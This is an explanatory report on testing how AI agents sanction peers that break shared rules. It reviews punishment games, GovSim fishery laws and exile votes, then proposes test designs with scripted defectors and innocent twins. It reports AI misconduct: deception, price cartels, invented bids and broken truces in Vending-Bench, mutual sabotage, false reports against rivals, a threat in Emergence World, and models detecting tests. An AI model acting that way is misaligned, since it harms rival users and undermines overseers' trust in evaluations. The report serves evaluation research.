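Punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but it slightly lowered the agents' contributions at every model size. At three of the six sizes, agents that gave more received clearly more punishment. Only the largest model mainly punished agents that gave little.

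Teo's agents showed no sign of the revenge that partly explains antisocial punishment among people. Agents that had just been punished were hardly more likely to punish in the next round. At two sizes, the generous agents were already the main targets in round 1, before any agent had been punished. Larger models with real tools can retaliate, as the Claude agents rewriting the same program did when attacked.

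Teo warns that which agents were punished changed with the wording of the instructions. The program that read the agents' answers also counted unreadable ones as no punishment, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded. The finding that contributions did not rise is more reliable because it held at all six sizes.

It also has some support from other models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models on several games, including a very similar one with punishment. Nine of the models allowed a comparison, and in four of those the option to punish significantly lowered final contributions, by up to 53% of the tokens each agent received. Contributions also tended to fall most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never punished anyone, and their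 contributions didn't change.

Part of the contrast with people arises because punishment had little room to raise most models' contributions. Without punishment, people's contributions decay to a low level, but eight of the eleven models with complete results still contributed at least 78% of their tokens in the last round, and two contributed everything. This lack of room doesn't explain why contributions fell, however, and most of Teo's groups had ample room to improve.

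### Norms by vote

Agents may manage shared resources better if they agree on rules. Much of the work on this builds on GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents share a resource such as a fishery, decide how much to take and discuss the results. Smaller models usually exhausted the resource. Cooperation improved when the instructions explained what would happen if everyone took too much.

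In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave agents less help, leaving them to learn from experience how fishing would affect everyone's later earnings. In each round, an agent decided how hard to fish, saw how a few others had done, and could pay to punish one of them. Every agent then proposed a norm in plain words, and the group voted on which to adopt. The agents themselves judged whether someone had broken it.

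A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish ran out or an agent starved. In a lake where fish bred quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted all 50 rounds, while groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agents lasted about 30. Altruistic instructions helped the larger models when fish bred slowly. But when fish were plentiful, some altruistic groups of smaller models caught so little that an agent starved.

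To test what made the groups last, the researchers removed the vote, the information about other agents' success, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups with only the information lasted 18, and groups with only the vote lasted 27, or 38 if their agents had started out selfish. This is fairly good evidence that an explicit, shared norm helps groups last longer.

The evidence on peer punishment is much weaker. Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off only in simulations with simple rule-following programs, and cooperation then collapsed sooner. All the language-model groups in the main comparison could punish, so we can't tell whether punishment helped them survive.

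### Laws, fines and exile

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write laws that the simulation then enforced. In this version of GovSim, called GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 fish a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. The fish left after each harvest double in number, up to the lake's capacity.

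After fishing, any agent could propose a law written as a short computer program. The simulation tested it on a copy of the lake and showed the agents a preview. They adopted the law if a majority voted for it. Laws could limit catches, fine agents that took too much, redistribute savings or exile a member. Once adopted, a law ran automatically in every later round, so no agent had to spend its own fish on enforcement.

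Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, running each five times under every condition. The table shows how often a group reached the twelfth round without anyone starving. Exiled agents didn't count as starved.

| Condition | No laws | Agents write laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance: the lake can feed seven agents | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough fish for five over the whole game | 5.0% | 5.0% |
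| Fatal scarcity: the lake shrinks until it can feed only four | 0% | 2.5% |
| Fatal scarcity, with extended reasoning | – | 27.5% |
| Fatal scarcity, with a stock of savings to share | – | 27.5% |
| Fatal scarcity, with one agent able to pass laws alone | – | 15.0% |

The gain of 22.5 percentage points under abundance is promising but uncertain. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, or 21% after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. Under fatal scarcity, laws alone made practically no difference.

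Agents could have saved most of a group by exiling one member early. They often proposed exile, but when the preview showed who would be exiled, they passed only 1.6% of the proposals, compared with 35% of proposals to limit catches. Many of the exile proposals would also have removed more agents than necessary. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of 118 would have removed at least two agents, and only one of those 91 passed.

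Rehm then held about 2,400 separate votes on variations of one law. Only 8% of votes favoured the law when the preview named an agent that would have to leave at once, but 55% did when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody. Most agents mentioned the removal when explaining their votes on the delayed version, so they hadn't simply overlooked it. The five owners of the search service might therefore find it easier to agree on a rule for removing agents before anyone has broken the quota. But agents might also approve a harsh or unfair rule for the same reason.

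Exile in these simulations mainly left fewer agents to feed, and an exiled agent need not have broken any norm. Reluctance to exile an innocent peer is different from leniency towards a defector. Another of Rehm's tests comes closer to the case of E. Some voters read that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, and the proposed law met none of these conditions. Support for removing a peer fell by 28 points, compared with only 10 when voters read that the removed agent would not survive. Models can evidently give weight to fair procedure if someone tells them what the procedure is.

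### Teaching a model to resist hostile agents

A developer might instead train a model to stand up for itself. Anthropic's experience suggests that this can make the model more dishonest towards everyone else.

The evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, well ahead of its rivals from Google and OpenAI. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, says that in the competitive Arena version, the instructions include a threat to shut down the less profitable agents.

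Anderson attributes Claude's misconduct in the Arena partly to training against hostile agents, which Anthropic left out for Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that this training also covered business skills and that Anthropic found it had contributed to dishonesty.

Anthropic's own tests, reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, found that the model was markedly more honest when working as an agent but somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, such as resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in material it read. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the missing training probably explains the drop in robustness.

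Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. The testers found none of the deception or power-seeking they had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.8 earned much less. It still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models, so Anderson goes too far in saying that the behaviour disappeared.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but two successive models probably differ in more than one part of their training. The part that the company removed also covered both making money and resisting hostile agents, and the training in making money could by itself have taught the model to lie.

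Leaving that training out of one model did not stop a later one from colluding. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the rival's prices.

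Claude Opus 5 then set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids and breaking truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. A good general score evidently doesn't guarantee good conduct under competition. If A's owner chose such a model to protect A against E, A might keep its calls safe from E but break its own agreements with B and C.

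### Why the results differ

Reasoning was associated with free riding in the game with two groups, but it raised survival under fatal scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%. One possible explanation is that reasoning leads models to follow their incentives more closely. An agent earns more by free riding in a public goods game, whereas an agent in the fishery may starve if it lets the lake collapse.

A test by Bin Tareaf gives this explanation some support. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and neither gets anything if the other player refuses. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who refused received 40 points, which made it profitable to refuse any offer below 40. Of the twelve models, only the one with reasoning training consistently refused offers up to 37 and accepted offers of 40 or more. Similarly, an instruction to think step by step cut Qwen3-8B's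 cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points.

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In Rehm's votes under fatal scarcity, agents approved their own removal 91% of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, but 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. Bin Tareaf found that Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less in the prisoner's dilemma when the two choices were listed in the opposite order. This is more worrying than Rehm's result, because it is understandable that an instruction about values changes behaviour.

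Such fragility was uncommon. When Bin Tareaf changed only the presentation of the same information, behaviour changed significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content, for example by giving agents a selfish personality, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. An owner who tests only one version of the instructions could still miss a change in behaviour that a different wording would cause.

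Model size has no simple effect. Teo's largest model chose its targets more sensibly than the smaller ones did, but it also contributed least. In Gupta and colleagues' fishery, the larger models coped better when fish bred slowly, though some smaller ones did well when fish were plentiful. It is also hard to compare sizes across model families because of differences between developers and generations.

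The form of enforcement probably explains some of the remaining difference in results. An agent that punishes a peer may choose the wrong target, but once the group has passed a law limiting everyone's catch, no agent has to choose a target. The better results for voted norms and laws therefore don't show that the agents in those studies were wiser about punishment.

### From tokens to work

These games are most useful for comparing conditions. If a group does better when the researcher adds a vote and changes nothing else, the vote is probably the reason. The games also show that an owner can't assume a model will punish the right agent, or punish at all.

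Token games are much less useful for predicting how often a working agent would punish. Their instructions offer punishment as one of a few possible moves, at a fixed price, which may itself invite agents to use it. In Bin Tareaf's typical model, agents bought punishment in 97% of runs. On the search service, A would first have to think of punishing E and then find a way to do it.

Models' training data may also include accounts of the original experiments. Bin Tareaf found that eight of eleven models began the public goods game with contributions close to people's, but none finished close to them. This might happen if a model reproduced people's typical opening contributions from its training data but did not respond to events as people do. Changing the payoffs, as in the ultimatum game, is a good way to check whether a model is responding to the situation or repeating a familiar result.

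The biggest difference between these games and real work is that players in the games don't need their tokens for anything else. An agent at work has a task to finish, and a defector may be obstructing it. The Claude agents sabotaged one another's programs even though their instructions didn't list punishment as an option. An agent that spends 3 tokens to punish a free rider in a game may be unwilling to use 3 of its owner's calls when a deadline is near, or it may use its tools to do far more damage.

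## How can an agent's response to defection be tested?

Asking A how it would treat an agent that overran the quota would tell A's owner almost nothing. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test, such as how often they would give up a correct answer under pressure. The predictions barely matched what the models did, with a correlation of 0.04 (1 would be a perfect match). Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them the same question about AI agents in general did about as well, at 0.28. The models also described themselves as less harmful than a typical agent.

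*AgentHabit* (2026) found a similar gap in everyday tasks. When asked how they handle conflicting constraints, 14 models always said they explain the conflict and offer an alternative, but they did so in about 43% of observed cases. The owner therefore has to put A in the situation and watch what it does.

### A scripted defector

The tester can build a copy of the search service and give A a real research task with a deadline. B, C, D and E are scripts. All five keep to 20 calls a minute for an hour, so the quota is a settled norm by the time E breaks it. Scripts are simpler than real agents, but they do exactly the same thing in every run. Zarov and colleagues used a language model to play the agents that urged others to join a cyberattack. They had to switch to a different version of it for the last three checkpoints, so the pressure on the tested agents was not quite the same throughout.

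The tester then changes one factor at a time:

| Factor | Standard case | Changed case |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | E makes 40 calls | E makes 22 calls |
| Repetition | One overrun | Three overruns in 20 minutes |
| Evidence of intent | E gives no reason | E says its deadline matters more than the quota |
| Legitimacy of the norm | All five owners agreed to the quota | The agents set the quota themselves to keep out a sixth owner |
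| Cost of responding | A message uses 1 call | A message uses 50 calls |
| Available channels | A can reach E, the operator and its own owner | A can reach only E |
| Repair | E keeps the extra calls | E gives 20 calls back |

If A responds the same way to 22 calls as to 40, it isn't weighing the harm. Using 50 calls to complain about a single overrun that took 5 from it would show that it isn't weighing its owner's budget either.

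The versions of a test should differ as little as possible. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave agents software-repair tasks that they could not complete without editing a protected test file. Some agents read that a peer had edited the file and nobody had penalised it, while others read that the edit had been blocked and reversed. The two versions differed by one sentence, so any difference in behaviour beyond chance would have come from what the agents read about enforcement. No agent in either version edited the file.

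At 100 runs each, the standard case and seven changed cases need 800 runs. Testing every combination of the seven factors would take 2⁷ × 100 = 12,800 runs. But factors can interact, as the large experiment on punishment among people showed, so the tester should add a few combinations that are likely to matter. For example, an agent that overruns three times and repays the calls each time is a harder case than either change alone.

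Leaving out a test condition can hide a large effect. Zarov and colleagues had their model play a public goods game at ten checkpoints during its training. Without punishment, average contributions fell from 81% of the tokens at one checkpoint to 31% at a later one. With punishment available, they stayed between 94% and 97% throughout, so testing only that condition would have missed the drop.

### The innocent agent that looks guilty

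Some test runs should contain no defection. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins had GPT-4o agents watch a player keep all $10 it had instead of sharing. The agents could then pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Agents without individual personalities punished every time. But the player never shared, so we can't tell whether these agents were punishing selfishness or would have punished anyone.

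In Zarov and colleagues' simulated fishery, agents could report overfishing to an authority, but none ever did. Since the agents asked for close to the sustainable catch at every checkpoint, this is weak evidence about whether they would have reported a real offender.

A harder control uses an innocent agent that behaves like a guilty one. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests software for finding unauthorised AI agents on company computers, calls this a *behavioural twin*. The twin runs the same script as the unauthorised agent and connects to the internet in the same pattern, but contacts a different service. Software that checks only behaviour has to flag both programs or neither.

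E's twin would make the same 40 calls in the same minutes, but because the operator had ordered a load test. If A can't find this out, it has to treat the two alike, and the tester learns only how cautious A is. The tester should therefore let A discover the deciding fact by asking, for example in the operator's reply to a question. An agent that penalises 90% of defectors and 85% of twins hardly distinguishes them. One that penalises 70% of defectors and 5% of twins misses more defections but is much safer to deploy.

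### What to measure

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) sorts the actions of customer service agents by whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. We can sort test runs the same way, by whether the case called for a sanction and whether A imposed one. Each run is then a justified sanction, a missed defection, a wrongful sanction or correct restraint. The tester knows which cases called for a sanction because they wrote E's script.

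| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful sanctions | Share of runs without a defection in which A penalised E |
| Missed defections | Share of runs with a defection worth answering in which A neither responded nor told anyone |
| Proportion | Calls the penalty takes from E, divided by calls E took from the others |
| Time to restored cooperation | Minutes from E's return to 20 calls until A swaps search results with it again |
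| Accuracy of escalation | Share of cases needing a person that A escalated, and share of A's escalations that needed one |
| Harm to bystanders | Calls that B, C and D lose because of A's response |
| Group total | Tasks that all five agents finish |

The tester has to report the rates of both wrongful sanctions and missed defections, because an agent can avoid the first by never responding and the second by always responding. The tester should also split wrongful sanctions by severity, because a mistaken warning does far less harm than a mistaken removal. Johnson makes a similar distinction by setting a limit only on wrongful sanctions from the second step of the ladder upwards. That limit also covers sanctions against broken agents, so a penalty for a faulty retry loop would count as wrongful.

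A test of proportion needs a number because people disagree about what counts as "harsh". One such number is the calls the defector loses divided by the calls it took from the others. If E takes 60 calls and then loses 100 under a temporary limit, the ratio is 1.7. If E is instead removed for an eight-hour day, it loses 9,600 calls and the ratio is 160.

In some runs, A will never resume the swap. The tester should record these as "not restored within an hour" and keep them in the results, because dropping them would make an agent that holds permanent grudges look quick to forgive.

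Counting escalations without reading them can give a false impression of caution. One set of Zhang's three-agent teams escalated ten times in seven runs, but all ten messages came from a single run and were complaints that an editing tool was broken.

The total number of tasks the group finishes can hide an injustice. If A gets an innocent E removed, the other four agents can use E's calls, so the total might not change.

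### No errors in 100 trials

Suppose A meets 100 innocent twins and excludes none of them. Its true rate of wrongful exclusion could still be about 3%. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If an agent wrongly excludes an innocent agent with probability p in each independent trial, its chance of making no such mistake in 100 trials is (1 − p)^100, which equals 5% when p is 2.95%. After 100 clean trials, the tester can therefore rule out error rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials approximates this limit well unless there are very few trials. On a platform with 1,000 such cases a month, an agent with a 3% error rate might wrongly exclude 30 innocent agents.

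| Trials without an error | Highest true rate the tester can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Many published results are near the top of this table. Zhang had at most seven runs in each condition, and Zarov and colleagues had 30 runs per checkpoint. With so few runs, the zero error rates they observed are compatible with true error rates that no platform would accept.

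Repeating one scenario also adds less evidence than it seems to. If the 100 trials are ten scenarios run ten times each, and A's errors depend entirely on the scenario, the tester effectively has ten trials and can't rule out an error rate of 26%. Varying the wording, the log format and the innocent explanation is better than running the same case again.

### From one agent to a population

Suppose A passes all these tests by taking 20 calls from E after E's confirmed overrun of 20. That is proportionate if only A responds. But if B, C and D run on the same model and do the same, E loses 80 calls. Alternatively, each of the four may leave the response to the others, so nobody responds. Testing A only with scripted agents would not reveal either problem.

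Zarov and colleagues observed a failure of this second kind in a simulated crew of eight that was running out of air, where two members had to leave for the other six to survive. In 2 of 30 runs at the final checkpoint, the crew drew lots, but most of those drawn declined to go. One posted that it was happy to leave if the group thought it should, but the group waited too, and the air ran out.

Anderson argues more generally that safe agents don't necessarily make a safe group, and notes that companies hardly test whether groups are safe. As of August 2026, Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in the reports companies published with their models, apart from some basic tests of group capabilities for Claude Opus 5.

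The tester can start by replacing the scripted B, C and D with copies of A and counting how often all four make the same mistake. If each wrongly accused E's twin in 10% of runs and their errors were independent, all four would do so in 1 run in 10,000. Even a few unanimous mistakes in 100 runs would show that the errors are not independent.

*Mixed models* should come next, though they won't make the errors independent either. *Taxi* (2026) compared how four agents, running on models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, judged the same 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in software. All four were wrong about 574 warnings, when about 120 would be expected if their errors were independent. But nearly half of these shared errors came from one code repository whose official answers look doubtful. Without that repository, the figures were 309 and 65. When every agent fails the same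 scenario, the tester should first check whether the scenario is at fault.

Mixing different agents can help or do harm. Zhang's mixed teams recognised that the task was contradictory in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three identical agents, though a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. In *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated town, an agent called Kade that ran on Claude Sonnet broke no rules in 1,826 actions among copies of its own model. In a town with mixed models, an agent running on Gemini Flash burned down Kade's home and the library twice, and Kade threatened that agent. The threat was a single mild incident, but a test among copies of Kade's model could not have produced it.

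The tester should also raise the share of defectors step by step, for example from 0 to 10 of 20 agents, to find out when the others stop complying. It also matters whether the tested agent is in the majority. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) distinguishes *resident* tests, where most of the population runs the tested agent, from *visitor* tests, where the tested agent joins a population of others. For the quota, a resident test would show whether A's way of responding survives a few defectors, and a visitor test would show whether A adapts to a group that already has its own way of dealing with them.

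Finally, the test should cover *abuse of the sanction*. The tester can script B to file false reports against A, as Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents did against their rivals. The tester should also check whether A files more reports when it would receive a share of the removed agent's calls than when the operator keeps those calls in reserve.

### What existing test environments leave out

The largest of these studies, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses almost the same example as the shared quota. In its example, AI assistants with different owners share a rate-limited service that slows down if too many use it heavily. The researchers asked three models to write strategies for a public goods game and two other social dilemmas, some for a user who cared about the group and some for a selfish user. The models then turned each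 strategy into a short program. The researchers could run the resulting 9,216 programs in groups of up to 256 without calling a language model in every round.

The researchers varied the share of selfish programs and measured the group's earnings on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. They also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. After many generations, the results depended heavily on group size:

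| Game | Earnings in groups of 4 | Earnings in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

A test with only five agents could therefore greatly overestimate cooperation in a service with hundreds. But each program in the study could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. It couldn't send a message, identify a defector or impose a sanction, so it could respond only by ceasing to cooperate. The study gives good reason to worry about large groups without enforcement, but it can't show how well any form of enforcement works.

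Zhang's environment has the channels that this one lacks. Three agents share a code repository and a message board, and can escalate to a human. The agents usually checked a peer's claim against the code before acting on it. But the rule in Zhang's environment protects a test file, and an agent that breaks the rule takes nothing from its peers. An agent under E's pressure has a loss to recover and might be less patient.

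| Test environment | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | Group earnings as the share of selfish agents grows | Messages, identities and sanctions |
| Zhang | Whether agents break a rule, stop or escalate when a task is impossible | Harm to the agents that have to respond |
| Smith and colleagues | Cooperation with unfamiliar partners | Whether a sanction hits the right agent |
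| Ye and Steinhardt | Removal of good and bad agents | Penalties milder than removal |
| Zarov and colleagues | Cooperation, refusal and reporting during training | Innocent agents that look guilty |

Smith and colleagues ran a contest in which researchers submitted agents without knowing the final scenarios or partners, which guards against tuning an agent to one test. The agents did worst where they had to persuade others or enforce norms. GovSim mainly measures how long a shared resource lasts, and Vending-Bench Arena mainly measures how much money a business makes, so neither has a score for wrongful sanctions.

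### Agents that recognise a test

In a test, an agent may behave well only because it suspects that someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model so often said that it was being tested.

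However, a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which willingness to comply with requests shifted by more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

The tester can check whether A behaves differently when it recognises a test. Li and colleagues' tool can estimate how easily a model recognises a particular test. The tester should compare the test with real transcripts from the same family of models, because Li and colleagues found that how test-like a transcript seemed depended partly on which model wrote it. The tester can then run an obvious version of the quota test and a more realistic one, built from real traffic logs with irregular call times. If A penalises 2% of innocent twins in the obvious version and 9% in the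 realistic one, the owner should rely on the 9% figure.

### Who marks the test?

The service's log records how many calls each agent made and lost, so a simple program can calculate most of the measures. Deciding whether A's message to E was a fair warning or a threat takes judgement, and testers often leave that to another language model.

Im's results are a reason for caution about model judges, which can be consistent and still be wrong. Im ran 2,160 customer service conversations and had a model judge each one twice. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. In 11 conversations that human reviewers had checked, the agent made a change that company policy prohibited, such as cancelling a flight booking. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11, and a stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, the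 stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A rule that used no model, and only compared whether a change was due with whether one had happened, also caught all 11.

Model judges do better on narrow questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three model judges with human reviewers on 200 runs by coding agents. The judges and reviewers agreed closely on questions such as whether the agent had damaged its environment, but less well on whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. A tester should therefore ask a judge whether one message contains a threat, rather than whether A handled the whole dispute well.

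Comparing the judge with people on a sample also makes it possible to correct its results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate, and the simplest correction of this kind takes one line. Suppose the judge flags 80% of real threats and 5% of harmless messages. If it flags 12% of A's messages, the true share of threats is about:

(12 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 9.3%

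Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence, since both may make the same mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt's judge agreed with a more expensive one on 81% to 89% of agents, and it tended to miss real violations more than to flag false ones.

### Prompts that give away the answer

A test's instructions can produce the behaviour that the tester hopes to discover. Under Zhang's own instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 escalated to a human in all 13 runs in which it had no information about a peer or a permission. Under instructions adapted from an existing benchmark, which told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, it escalated in none of seven runs. It never edited the protected file under either set of instructions, so the wording affected whether it told a human about the problem but not whether it kept the rule. Zhang's instructions also told agents never to treat a peer's behaviour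 as permission, which may partly explain why news of a peer's edit had so little effect.

Ye and Steinhardt's agents likewise had instructions to report violations, so the number of reports shows little about what agents would do unprompted. Listing an action as an option, such as punishment in the token games, can also hint that agents should take it.

Telling an agent who will see its response also matters. When Cross and colleagues gave their agents personalities, 64.8% of them punished the selfish player when a future partner would learn of it, and 48.9% did when nobody would. A test in which A's response is always public could therefore overestimate how often A would act on a private log.

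The tester should use the instructions the owner plans to deploy, in several wordings, and add a version that doesn't mention defectors. Suppose A spares the innocent twin only when its instructions tell it to ask about load tests. The owner can keep that instruction, but has no reason to expect A to take the same care when the innocent explanation is a missed update or a faulty clock.
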